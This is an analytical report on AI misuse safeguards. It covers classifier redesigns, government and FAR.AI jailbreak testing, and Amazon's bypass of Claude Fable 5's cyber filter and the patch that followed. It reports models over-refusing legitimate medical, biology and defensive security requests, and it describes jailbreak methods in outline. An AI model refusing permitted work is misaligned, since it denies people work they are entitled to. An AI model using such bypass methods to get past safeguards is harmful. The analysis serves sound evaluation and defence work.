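| System | Extra computing, relative to the first generation | Serious vulnerabilities per million test queries | Production traffic refused |
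|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold saving in computing relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most computing of any system in the table. The saving relative to the first generation is about 29-fold. Anthropic's post about the redesign, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports that the new system needs about 1% of the computing used to run Claude Opus 4.

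The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting December 1, 2025. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38% the year before, but that earlier figure came from a small sample and a different list of forbidden content. The drop is just under a third when measured against the 0.073% that the researchers found for their own version of the first-generation system. The final system also refused slightly more than the two intermediate ones. The measurements come from different periods and models, so small differences mean little, but the redesign seems to have reduced computing costs much more than refusals.

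### What "no universal jailbreak found" means

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the final system. They found one serious vulnerability, which Cunningham and colleagues define as an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, in the sense of an attack that gets all eight questions answered to that standard.

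Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours of testing is good evidence that such jailbreaks have become hard to find, but not that none exist. Participants in the public challenge found one, or two counting the borderline case, in about 3,700 hours. If the final system were as easy to break, 1,736 hours of testing would still have found none roughly 40% to 60% of the time. The people, questions and prizes differed, so these percentages are only a guide, but they suggest that the result is weak evidence of improvement over the 2025 system.

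The same goes for the fall in serious vulnerabilities from 8.8 to 5.1 per million queries, which is based on five discoveries in the two-stage system and one in the final system. If the final system had been as vulnerable as the two-stage one, testers would still have found one or none about half the time.

The result also depends on who tests the system. In the paid testing of the two-stage system, too, no single jailbreak got it to answer every question in close to full detail. But according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside that programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic also had government institutes in Britain and the United States attack various versions. Paid human testers are evidently not the strongest attackers available, and automated attackers have been improving quickly, as GPT-Red shows.

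A jailbreak that gets past the filter may still produce poor advice. On a set of difficult science questions, some jailbreaks reduced the model's score from 74% to as low as 32%, probably because the model had to follow the attacker's convoluted instructions while answering. Other jailbreaks lowered the score less, and Anthropic expects that attackers could find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

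More capable models also need better filters. A filter that lets through one attack in a thousand is more worrying when the model knows more about making weapons. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

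### Who the filter blocks

A refusal rate of 0.05% means that the filter blocks one request in 2,000, and most people will never notice it. But most people rarely ask about anything near the boundary. If group $g$ sends a share $w_g$ of all requests and the filter blocks a share $F_g$ of them, the overall rate is

$$F = \sum_g w_g F_g$$

Suppose biologists send one request in a thousand. If the filter blocked half of their requests and no others, its overall refusal rate would be only 0.05%.

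The 2025 paper shows that the burden was uneven. The updated system's false-positive rate was 1.5% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26.05% on chemistry questions from GPQA, which are written for people with advanced training. In ordinary WildChat conversations about chemistry, the classifiers blocked 3.4% on top of the 3.6% that Claude already refused. This increase was about nine times the increase on general traffic.

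Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally flagged fewer harmless requests while catching as many attacks, and concluded that the mistakes came mostly from limited ability. A small classifier may be unable to tell advanced chemistry from dangerous chemistry. This suggests that filters should improve as models do, but developers also want filters that use little compute. The probe that kept the redesign's compute use so low flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

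A deliberately broad filter can block many legitimate questions. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. The next month, before Anthropic narrowed the filter, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) found in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* that the model refused 17.4% of a set of medical exam questions. Two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4%. Over nine in ten of the refused questions were about basic science, the part of the exam that medical students take first.

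On a test of diagnosing rare diseases from symptoms, Fable 5 refused 99.4% of cases. The refusals contained no text, which suggests a filter, although outsiders can't see which part of the system stopped the answer. When Fable 5 did answer the exam questions, it got 96.6% right, so the refusals kept students and doctors from using a very good source.

Security staff have a similar problem. Borges, Price and Levinson (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied how models respond to authorised defensive work that is worded like an attack. The models refused 43.8% of requests for help hardening systems against intruders and 34.3% of requests for help analysing malicious software. They refused more often when users said they had permission. These refusals came from the models themselves, but a classifier trained on examples could easily learn the same bias if its harmless examples include too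 little defensive work.

Filters for weapons content can also interfere with programming. Anthropic's help page *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's safety filters* warns that the filters may react to encoded data, including the strings of letters and digits that identify versions of a program. These strings are common in software work and have nothing to do with biology or chemistry, but they can resemble attempts to hide a message.

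*BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of dangerous and harmless biology questions, tested 52 models and found that a model can refuse more requests in high-risk areas without over-refusing biology questions in general. Developers could show whether their own filters achieve this by publishing the refusal rate for specialist questions alongside the rate for all traffic, as Sharma and colleagues did for chemistry.

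## Outside testers: government institutes and a public ranking

Most results for commercial models so far come from the companies that sell them. A company that tests its own safeguards chooses the attacks and decides which results to publish. Outsiders have less reason to make a product look safe, and they can run the same test on several companies' models. How much they find depends heavily on the access they get.

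### Government testers at Anthropic

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test AI systems. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes about a year of voluntary work in which both bodies attacked the company's Constitutional Classifiers on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They started with early versions before release and continued testing afterwards.

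Anthropic gave these testers far more access than an ordinary user gets. They could try unreleased filters and models with protection ranging from none to full, and they used an unprotected model as a standard for judging how harmful a jailbroken answer was. They also had documents explaining the design, its known weaknesses, and the specific requests the filters should block. They could see the classifiers' scores, while an ordinary attacker learns only whether a request got through.

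With so much help, the testers should find flaws faster than a stranger would, so they may discover jailbreaks that most attackers could not. They found several kinds of flaws. If they had found none, that would have been much better evidence of security than a week in which nobody found a flaw in a public contest.

| Kind of flaw | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|
| Prompt injections aimed at the classifiers | Patched |
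| Harmful requests in disguised or encoded form | Improved detection |
| Universal jailbreaks tailored to Anthropic's defences | Targeted changes to the filters |
| A universal jailbreak that standard detection missed | Restructured the safeguards |
| An automated system that strengthens weak jailbreaks | Repair still under way in September 2025 |

Anthropic could have patched only the jailbreak that led to the restructuring, but decided that this would leave the underlying weakness in place. It did not say what the new design was, but it may have been the exchange classifier that the company described four months later, which reads a request and its answer together.

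At critical times Anthropic and the testers were in contact every day, so a repair could begin while the search continued. Anthropic doesn't report attack success rates, how long the repairs took, or whether they made the filters block more harmless requests. The effect on harmless requests matters because Anthropic's own test of rapid retraining had made its filter block more harmless biology questions.

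In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that a fully automated method had produced universal jailbreaks for two of the strongest filters in use, Anthropic's and OpenAI's. The institute told both companies before publishing, and both developed defences. It withheld the attack text, the code and some details of the algorithm. The institute advised defenders to look for suspicious patterns across many requests, because improving a filter that judges each exchange separately may not be enough.

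UK AISI ran these tests on accounts that were exempt from bans. An ordinary account that kept setting off the filter would probably lose access, which is a simple form of the monitoring the institute recommends. But bans may not slow a determined attacker much. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, AI safety researcher Adam Gleave calls them weak because resellers make it cheap to get another account. He would rather require a minimum deposit, which adds a cost to each new account without making users prove their identity.

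### FAR.AI's ranking

UK AISI also compares companies. Its December 2025 review found weaknesses in every system tested and uneven protection across companies, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). But *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, points out that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them.

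FAR.AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley that Gleave leads, proposed one in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested the main models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and wrote software to combine them. The software assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose another 500.

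The researchers tried these on 360 harmful requests, divided equally among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half have an obviously harmful purpose. The other half are technical questions with little legitimate use, and two specialists reviewed each of them.

Running every combination on every request would have been too expensive, so each combination was first tried on eight requests per subject. If it worked on at least half of them, it was tried on 24 new ones, and if it again worked on at least half, it was tried on all 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak for a model if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one subject. An AI judge counted a reply as a success only if it complied, stayed on topic and contained at least half of the harmful details on a prepared list.

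| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | 0 | 0 | 18 | 63 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 chosen by an expert | 0 | 0 | 231 | 385 |
| Estimated cost of finding one by random search | over $14,000 | over $14,000 | $278 | $58 |

Small differences in how FAR.AI ran the tests can't explain a gap this large. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were at a slight disadvantage in the first stage because they ran at a medium reasoning setting while the other two models ran at high, and models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer.

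*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch announcement, overstates one result by saying that $58 was enough to get harmful information out of Grok 4.5 in every subject. The technical report counts a jailbreak even if it works in only one subject, and the expert's combinations included no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

The previous version, Grok 4.3, had ten in biology. In the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. SpaceXAI evidently made progress on biology without making the model safer overall. Readers would have trouble seeing this from a company's general statement that its new model is more resistant.

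The AI judge may also have made Grok and Gemini look safer in biology than they were. When Timm and colleagues checked it against human labels on 600 replies, it wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, but it missed 23.6% of the real successes and about a third of those in biology. If the misses were spread evenly across attacks, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and not count as universal. The ten universal jailbreaks found in Grok 4.3 show that the misses were not that even, but there were probably more universal jailbreaks than the table shows.

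### What the dollar figure means

FAR.AI ranks models by the cost of finding one universal jailbreak with its software. Leaving out a correction for combinations that are nearly the same, the cost is roughly

$$\text{cost to break} \approx \frac{c}{q}$$

where $c$ is the cost of testing one combination and $q$ is the share of combinations that are universal jailbreaks. For Grok 4.5, $q$ is 6.3%, so an attacker would need to test about 16 combinations, at under $4 each, to find one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it would take about 56, at around $5 each.

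This is easier to understand than an attack success rate, and it accounts for failed attempts. But much of $c$ is what the developer charges for using the model. If Google doubled its prices, the cost of breaking Gemini would roughly double without any change to its safeguards. The figure also assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, which took skilled people time to build.

A skilled attacker, though, would not search at random. Of the expert's combinations, 77% were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. At the same price per combination, finding one would cost about $5 for Grok and $11 for Gemini, so expertise is a bigger obstacle than money with these two models.

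The expert mostly found the same weak points as the random search, but succeeded more often. Across the ten pairings of these two models with the five subjects, the expert's success rates and the random search's had a correlation of 0.93. A developer could therefore use a cheap random search to find where its safeguards need work, without an expert.

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, $14,000 is a statistical lower limit. The researchers found no universal jailbreak among 1,000 random combinations, but by the $3/n$ rule, up to about 0.3% of combinations could still be universal. They count more than 100 million possible combinations, so 300,000 untested ones could work.

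The limit also applies only to someone who searches this way. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, including the UK institute's automated method, because running a separate search against each model would have cost too much. These attacks can be particularly effective against well-defended models. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the institute's testers had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either of the OpenAI models it tested over the next two months, though the two tests had different goals.

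Google DeepMind's Rohin Shah responded that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because jailbreaks differ in severity. This is a fair point about the count of 249, since FAR.AI did not check whether the jailbroken answers were accurate or would help an attacker. His point does less to explain why the same attacks failed on two competitors. All the requests concerned weapons or cyberattacks, and Timm and colleagues cite recent research finding that jailbreaks no longer make the most capable models much less competent.

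### A minimum standard

Along with the ranking, FAR.AI published the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Version 1.0 requires a model to resist the listed attack techniques and their combinations well enough that none reliably produces usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. A model that meets the standard may still be vulnerable to other attacks. FAR.AI based the standard on publicly described defences that several developers already use, so a model that fails it lacks protection that other companies already provide.

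That makes it a sensible minimum standard. The announcement suggests that governments could require it when buying AI systems, or use it to decide which models to examine more closely. A government official can ask why one company's model failed a test that two others passed without first deciding how safe a model needs to be.

To reach the standard, Timm and colleagues recommend several layers of defence, including filters on requests and answers, probes, and monitoring of the model's reasoning before it answers. If limited to one layer, Gleave would choose a monitor on a model that has to reason before it answers. Gleave explains in The Cognitive Revolution that a jailbroken model tends to write out in its reasoning what it is about to do. Gleave is more cautious about probes, because defences that read the same activations may fail together.

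Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement, so these safeguards are not quick to copy. The standard uses a fixed list of attacks, which can become outdated. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks change, which should help if the revisions come often enough. It keeps some details of the successful jailbreaks out of its public report, but gave the developers an unredacted version so they could fix the flaws.

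### The ranking ignores over-refusal

All 360 of FAR.AI's requests were harmful, so a model that refused everything would have tied for first place. The Minimal Standard has no limit on false positives either, unlike the rule SecWest described for replacing a filter.

FAR.AI, for example, tested Claude Fable 5 in mid-July, before Anthropic had narrowed the model's very broad biology filter. When Gleave asked how sake is fermented, the service treated this as a biology question and switched to a less capable model. A filter that broad makes Fable 5's perfect result in biology less impressive than it looks.

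GPT-5.6 Sol is better evidence that a model can be well protected without refusing many harmless requests. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in it either, and it rarely refused harmless biology questions. But in SecureBio's test it failed to refuse about a third of the requests it should have refused, so a model that resists FAR.AI's jailbreaks can still answer some questions that a specialist would want blocked.

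Gleave also argues that a very wide safety margin can work for biology but not for cybersecurity, because malicious software looks too much like ordinary system software and AI companies make their money from coding. FAR.AI ran into over-refusal itself while preparing the test. Commercial models often refused to rate whether its draft requests were harmful and technically sound, so it used open ones.

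Other rankings do measure both kinds of mistake. Scale Labs publishes an over-refusal score next to each model's risk score, although it ranks the models by risk alone. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on December 1 that covers harmful and harmless requests and tests whether refusals withstand common jailbreak techniques. FAR.AI could do something similar by adding harmless questions from the same five subjects and reporting how many each model answers.

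### Independence and its limits

FAR.AI could run its test without special permission because it used the same paid access as any customer. This protects it from a developer that wants to stop the test, but it also meant FAR.AI could not see which safeguard had blocked an attack. The government institutes could see inside Anthropic's system only because Anthropic let them.

Outside testers may also have reasons to stay on good terms with developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that FAR.AI tests unreleased models for developers, so it may work for some of the companies it ranks. They also describe confidentiality agreements that keep testers from publishing their findings. FAR.AI's willingness to publish such poor results for Google and SpaceXAI counts in its favour.

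Developers don't always fix the flaws that outside testers report. Gleave says that one developer treats a serious universal jailbreak as an emergency, while another replies that fixing it is not in its plans. According to FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, the organization's earlier findings did lead OpenAI and Google to make fixes to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The ranking's first edition also left out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters. Gleave says FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break one, compared with weeks for a determined expert attacking the best-protected commercial models. Attackers could still turn to open-weight models even if all the big American companies met the Minimal Standard, so FAR.AI plans to add them once it has worked out a fair standard.

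A ranking goes out of date quickly, even for the models it covers. Timm and colleagues tested for one week in late June and another in July. All four companies can change their filters without renaming the model. Anthropic rewrote Fable 5's biology filter in August, so the July result no longer describes the system customers use. Google and OpenAI have since released new models.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has more recent results from chemical and biological jailbreak tests on 54 models. A single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon, both added in November. Gray Swan uses different attacks and counts single attempts, so these rates can't show how much either company's defenses have changed since FAR.AI's test. They suggest that OpenAI was still ahead of Google in blocking help with chemical weapons,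 at least for these two models.

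## Claude Fable 5: a jailbreak, a withdrawal and a new filter

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way past the cybersecurity filters of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest public model at the time. The US government restricted the model three days after its release, and Anthropic took it offline for nearly three weeks. People found this flaw, whereas OpenAI had relied mainly on an AI attacker to find flaws in GPT-5.6. The patch was a retrained safety classifier, which is itself an AI system.

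### The release and the export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 together with Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Anthropic therefore gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets organisations look for flaws in their own software before attackers find them. Everyone else got Fable 5, which had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had applied to any model.

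When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the service passes it to a fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing, and tells the user (The Hacker News, 2026). The cyber classifier was deliberately broad, so it covered the early steps of an attack, such as scouting a network, as well as writing attack code.

Before the release, government testers from the United States and Britain, private organisations and Anthropic staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. SC Media reported that in Anthropic's launch tests of its cyber safeguards, attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8.

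By June 11, the Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and was one of the first Glasswing partners, promptly told Anthropic.

The next day, the Commerce Department put both models under export controls. The government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Anthropic now needed permission to give any foreign national access, including people living in the United States and its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Willison (2026), who ran a script that tried Fable 5 once a minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m. Nolan reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the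 White House to shut down* (2026) that the US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

The suspension also took a defensive tool away from the Glasswing partners. On June 26 the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

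### How the report reached the government

Reporters agree that Amazon told the administration about the flaw on June 11 but differ on how this came about. Herrera and Nolan's sources describe it as almost accidental. They say Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw during a call with White House officials about another subject, and the officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and stressed that he was also worried about other companies' models.

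The account in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) sounds more deliberate. Amazon called officials that evening to share its report, and at least five other companies called that night or the next morning. Nolan found it unclear whether Amazon had tested Fable 5 on its own initiative or at the White House's request. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had requested Amazon's feedback.

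At a House hearing, a Commerce Department official declined to confirm or deny a press report about Jassy's role, according to S&P Global. Amazon said that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the controls. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Nobody has publicly explained the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised it with the company.

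In every version of events, the government acted about a day after learning of the flaw. Researchers usually report a flaw privately so that the developer can repair it before anyone else has to act, but Anthropic had very little time to repair this one.

### Why finding flaws is hard to filter

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix any flaws in it. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, told Axios that the Amazon researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking the questions defenders normally ask. Anthropic chose to show her the report, so she may not be a typical reader, but her point is hard to dispute, because defenders have to find a flaw before they can repair it. An attacker can use the same discovery to break in.

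After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published the four categories of cyber use that it trains its classifiers to tell apart.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, self-spreading malware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a network to test it, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
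| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, fixing simple or known flaws, analysing malware | Allow, apart from some false positives |

The categories depend mainly on how much more a request would help attackers than defenders, not on whether the person asking is honest, which a classifier usually can't tell. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and find weaknesses, but much of that work falls under high-risk dual use, so Fable 5 should block it.

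A request to fix any flaws in a program could belong in any of the last three rows of the table. It is benign if the flaws are simple, low-risk if other models could find them, and high-risk if only a model as capable as Mythos 5 could. A classifier that reads the request would have to predict how difficult the flaws are before anyone has found them. The model's answer identifies the flaws, but a classifier that reads it still has to estimate whether a weaker model could have found them. The correct category can also change when another company releases a better model.

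The exploit code in Amazon's report is easier to classify, because Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and aims to block it. On June 12, Anthropic mentioned only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities". It acknowledged the exploit code on June 30, but still described the technique as involving only routine defensive work. That description seems a little generous, even though every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

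### The safety margin

Anthropic says it knowingly blocks many harmless cyber requests as a safety margin, which it made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

A simple calculation shows why a developer might do this. Let $p$ be the chance that a request is harmful, $H$ the damage from answering a harmful request, and $B$ the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking does more good than harm when

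$$pH > (1-p)B, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{B}{B+H}$$

If answering a harmful request is 200 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the developer should block any request with more than about a 0.5% chance of being harmful. About 199 of every 200 requests at that threshold are harmless. The 200 is only an illustration, but the formula helps explain why Fable 5 might need a wider margin than earlier models. A more capable model can do more damage, which raises $H$. The fallback lowers $B$, because a user whose request is blocked still gets an answer from Opus 4.8.

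The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks work on only one kind of request, and some of those unblock only behaviour inside the margin, which is unlikely to do harm. Anthropic put Amazon's finding in this group. It considers a jailbreak more serious if it unblocks a specific harmful behaviour, and most serious if it is universal.

This reasoning works best when a jailbreak makes a request look only slightly safer than it is. An attacker who can make a clearly harmful request look like ordinary debugging gets past the whole margin. A wide margin also makes small failures harder to explain to outsiders. Anthropic had to argue that Fable 5 was doing something its filters should have blocked, and that this was no cause for concern. The argument is consistent, but it was probably hard to make over the phone to officials worried about national security.

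### Whether Anthropic should have acted sooner

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and the government reluctantly imposed the controls. Sacks accused the company of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access.

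A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on June 12, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. An official described hours of conversations that began early that day. Both accounts are consistent with Anthropic keeping the models online until it received a legal order, but they differ on how much time and information the company had.

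Ninety minutes was too short to develop and test a repair, judging by Anthropic's 2025 trial of rapid retraining. But a temporary pause was possible, and the administration's criticism is most persuasive on that point. A pause of a few days would have been far less disruptive than what followed, although Anthropic could not have known that and believed the finding was harmless.

Anthropic mainly argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Officials were not persuaded, and one told Axios that the administration did not see other models as the same kind of threat because they were less capable than Mythos.

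Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what Amazon's researchers had obtained with it. The officials seem to have been more worried about what someone else might obtain from such a capable model. Showing that weaker models can find the same flaws addresses only what the researchers obtained. A better way to test the officials' concern would be to use the technique on software with flaws that only Mythos 5 is known to find, and check whether Fable 5 finds them too. Anthropic wrote that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but the tests it described covered only the flaws in Amazon's report.

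The two sides may also have disagreed about how secure a filter can be. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many experts in AI security say this is currently impossible, because every model can be jailbroken in some way and nobody knows a complete fix. Anthropic had said the same when it released Fable 5. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, nearly all new releases across the industry would stop.

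The experts have good evidence, including the automated jailbreaks that the UK AI Security Institute had reported four months earlier. But a developer that can't prevent all jailbreaks can still fix a particular one. In public, Sacks asked only for a fix to this one, and wrote that it "should be easily resolved".

Taking one model offline also gives limited protection. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, told *Fortune* that he had used a less powerful Claude model to take over a machine with ransomware in a demonstration that week. He thought the government should focus on making computer systems harder to attack.

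### The new filter

Over about two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with the government, Amazon and other partners, and trained a new classifier to block the behaviour the report described. Anthropic reported that the classifier stops Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Fable 5.1, described the general design of the company's cyber filters. Like the redesigned Constitutional Classifiers, they combine a probe with a separate classifier. To build the training data, Anthropic started with examples of harmful cyber requests and answers and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it worried about most. It then repeatedly added attacks written by its own automated attackers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the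 model acts as an agent, because these make large-scale abuse possible.

Anthropic had also used automated attackers to train the filters that Fable 5 launched with, but people at Amazon got past them within two days. The automated attackers may have missed the technique, or Anthropic may have directed them at more harmful behaviour. Either way, the bypass is a reason to keep human testers even when an AI attacker can make many more attempts. OpenAI's human testers similarly found problems with its "dots" agents that GPT-Red had not.

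Fable 5 now passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just shown could find the same flaws and produce the same exploit demonstration. Someone who repeated Amazon's experiment after the patch might therefore get much the same results, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stopped them. This fits Anthropic's stated aim of withholding the abilities that only the stronger model has. The patch mainly matters for flaws that Opus 4.8 can't find, and Amazon's report contained no such flaws.

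According to Anthropic's announcement, researchers from CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the export controls, so it had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic. But this is Anthropic's own account, and it includes no numbers. The judgement also covers the old safeguards, which Amazon had already bypassed, so it is weak evidence that the patch made much difference.

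The filter was only one reason the government lifted the controls. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to powerful new models, tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. *Fable's Return and Fallout* quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited weeks of negotiations with "significant progress". It is therefore hard to tell from the end of the controls how good officials thought the filter was.

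### How far the patch reaches

The 99% figure comes from testing the filter on the technique it was built to stop, and a repair nearly always does well on that test. The repairs tested in Rapid Response and CHASE did worse on attacks that differed from the ones used in training. Anthropic's announcement included no comparable figure for variations on Amazon's technique or for other techniques that lead to the same behaviour.

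How well the patch generalises depends on what the classifier learned to recognise. If it learned only the wording of Amazon's prompts, a small change might defeat it, but it would rarely interrupt other users. If it learned to recognise flaw-finding itself, it should also stop many related techniques, but it would interrupt programmers checking their own code. Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. This is mildly encouraging for security, because it suggests that the classifier learned at least partly to recognise flaw-finding itself.

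Even if the filter blocks the original technique 99% of the time, an attacker may get through by trying repeatedly, though Anthropic's monitoring could catch them. For this monitoring, Anthropic requires businesses that use Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days, which it admits is unpopular with customers.

Later tests covered serious jailbreaks better than narrow ones, and they do not show how many other narrow jailbreaks for finding flaws still worked. FAR.AI's July ranking counted only universal jailbreaks, so an attack like Amazon's, which unlocked mainly one kind of task, could easily have been excluded. As of September, Anthropic had found no evidence of a jailbreak for Fable 5.1 at the top level of its proposed severity scale, and described getting past the safeguards as "extremely difficult, though not impossible".

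### What the patch cost programmers

When Anthropic announced the patch, it did not say how much more often the new filter flagged harmless requests. At launch, The Hacker News reported that fallbacks occurred in under 5% of sessions, but this figure includes correct fallbacks as well as mistaken ones, on any subject. It also counts sessions, which can each contain many requests. Even an exact figure for July would show only the overall change in fallbacks, without isolating false positives.

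*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days of Fable 5's return, some users complained that the model had become more restrictive about coding. Anthropic replied that some routine coding tasks would go to Opus 4.8 and that it would try to separate misuse from legitimate work more accurately. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes customers' requests to different AI models, later told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of such interruptions.

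In the largest later change, Anthropic relaxed its rules to let users at every access level look for vulnerabilities in source code, the version of a program that people write and read. The change applied first to Claude Opus 5 and then, from September 1, to Fable 5.1. Anthropic still blocks searches for flaws in compiled binaries, the machine-readable versions that companies usually distribute. Defenders normally have the source code of their own software, while attackers often have only the binary.

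This is a sensible way to divide the requests, and a classifier can apply it much more easily than it can estimate how difficult a flaw will be to find. It works less well for open-source software, because attackers can read the code too. Some legitimate researchers also have to work from binaries, for example when a manufacturer won't share its code.

Within about two months of the patch, Anthropic was openly allowing most of what Amazon's researchers had needed a jailbreak to get, in a model with stronger cyber abilities than Fable 5. It still blocked exploit writing. Anthropic had always said that finding flaws in source code mostly helps defenders, so the new rule brought the filter closer to the company's view of the risk.

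*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026) reports that some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session after the September update. Interventions can fall because more requests are allowed, even if the classifier is no more accurate, so this figure doesn't show that it made 60% fewer mistakes. Suppose the classifier used to intervene 100 times, and 50 of those cases were requests to find flaws in source code. Allowing such requests would remove 50 interventions. If better training removed another 10, the total would fall by 60%, but only 10 percentage points would come from improved accuracy.

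Anthropic's own comparisons don't show how many harmless requests the July classifier blocked by mistake either. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, but the launch came before the July patch. It also found that Fable 5.1 blocked fewer defensive requests than Fable 5 in a sample of real requests to find vulnerabilities, but both the model and the rules had changed.

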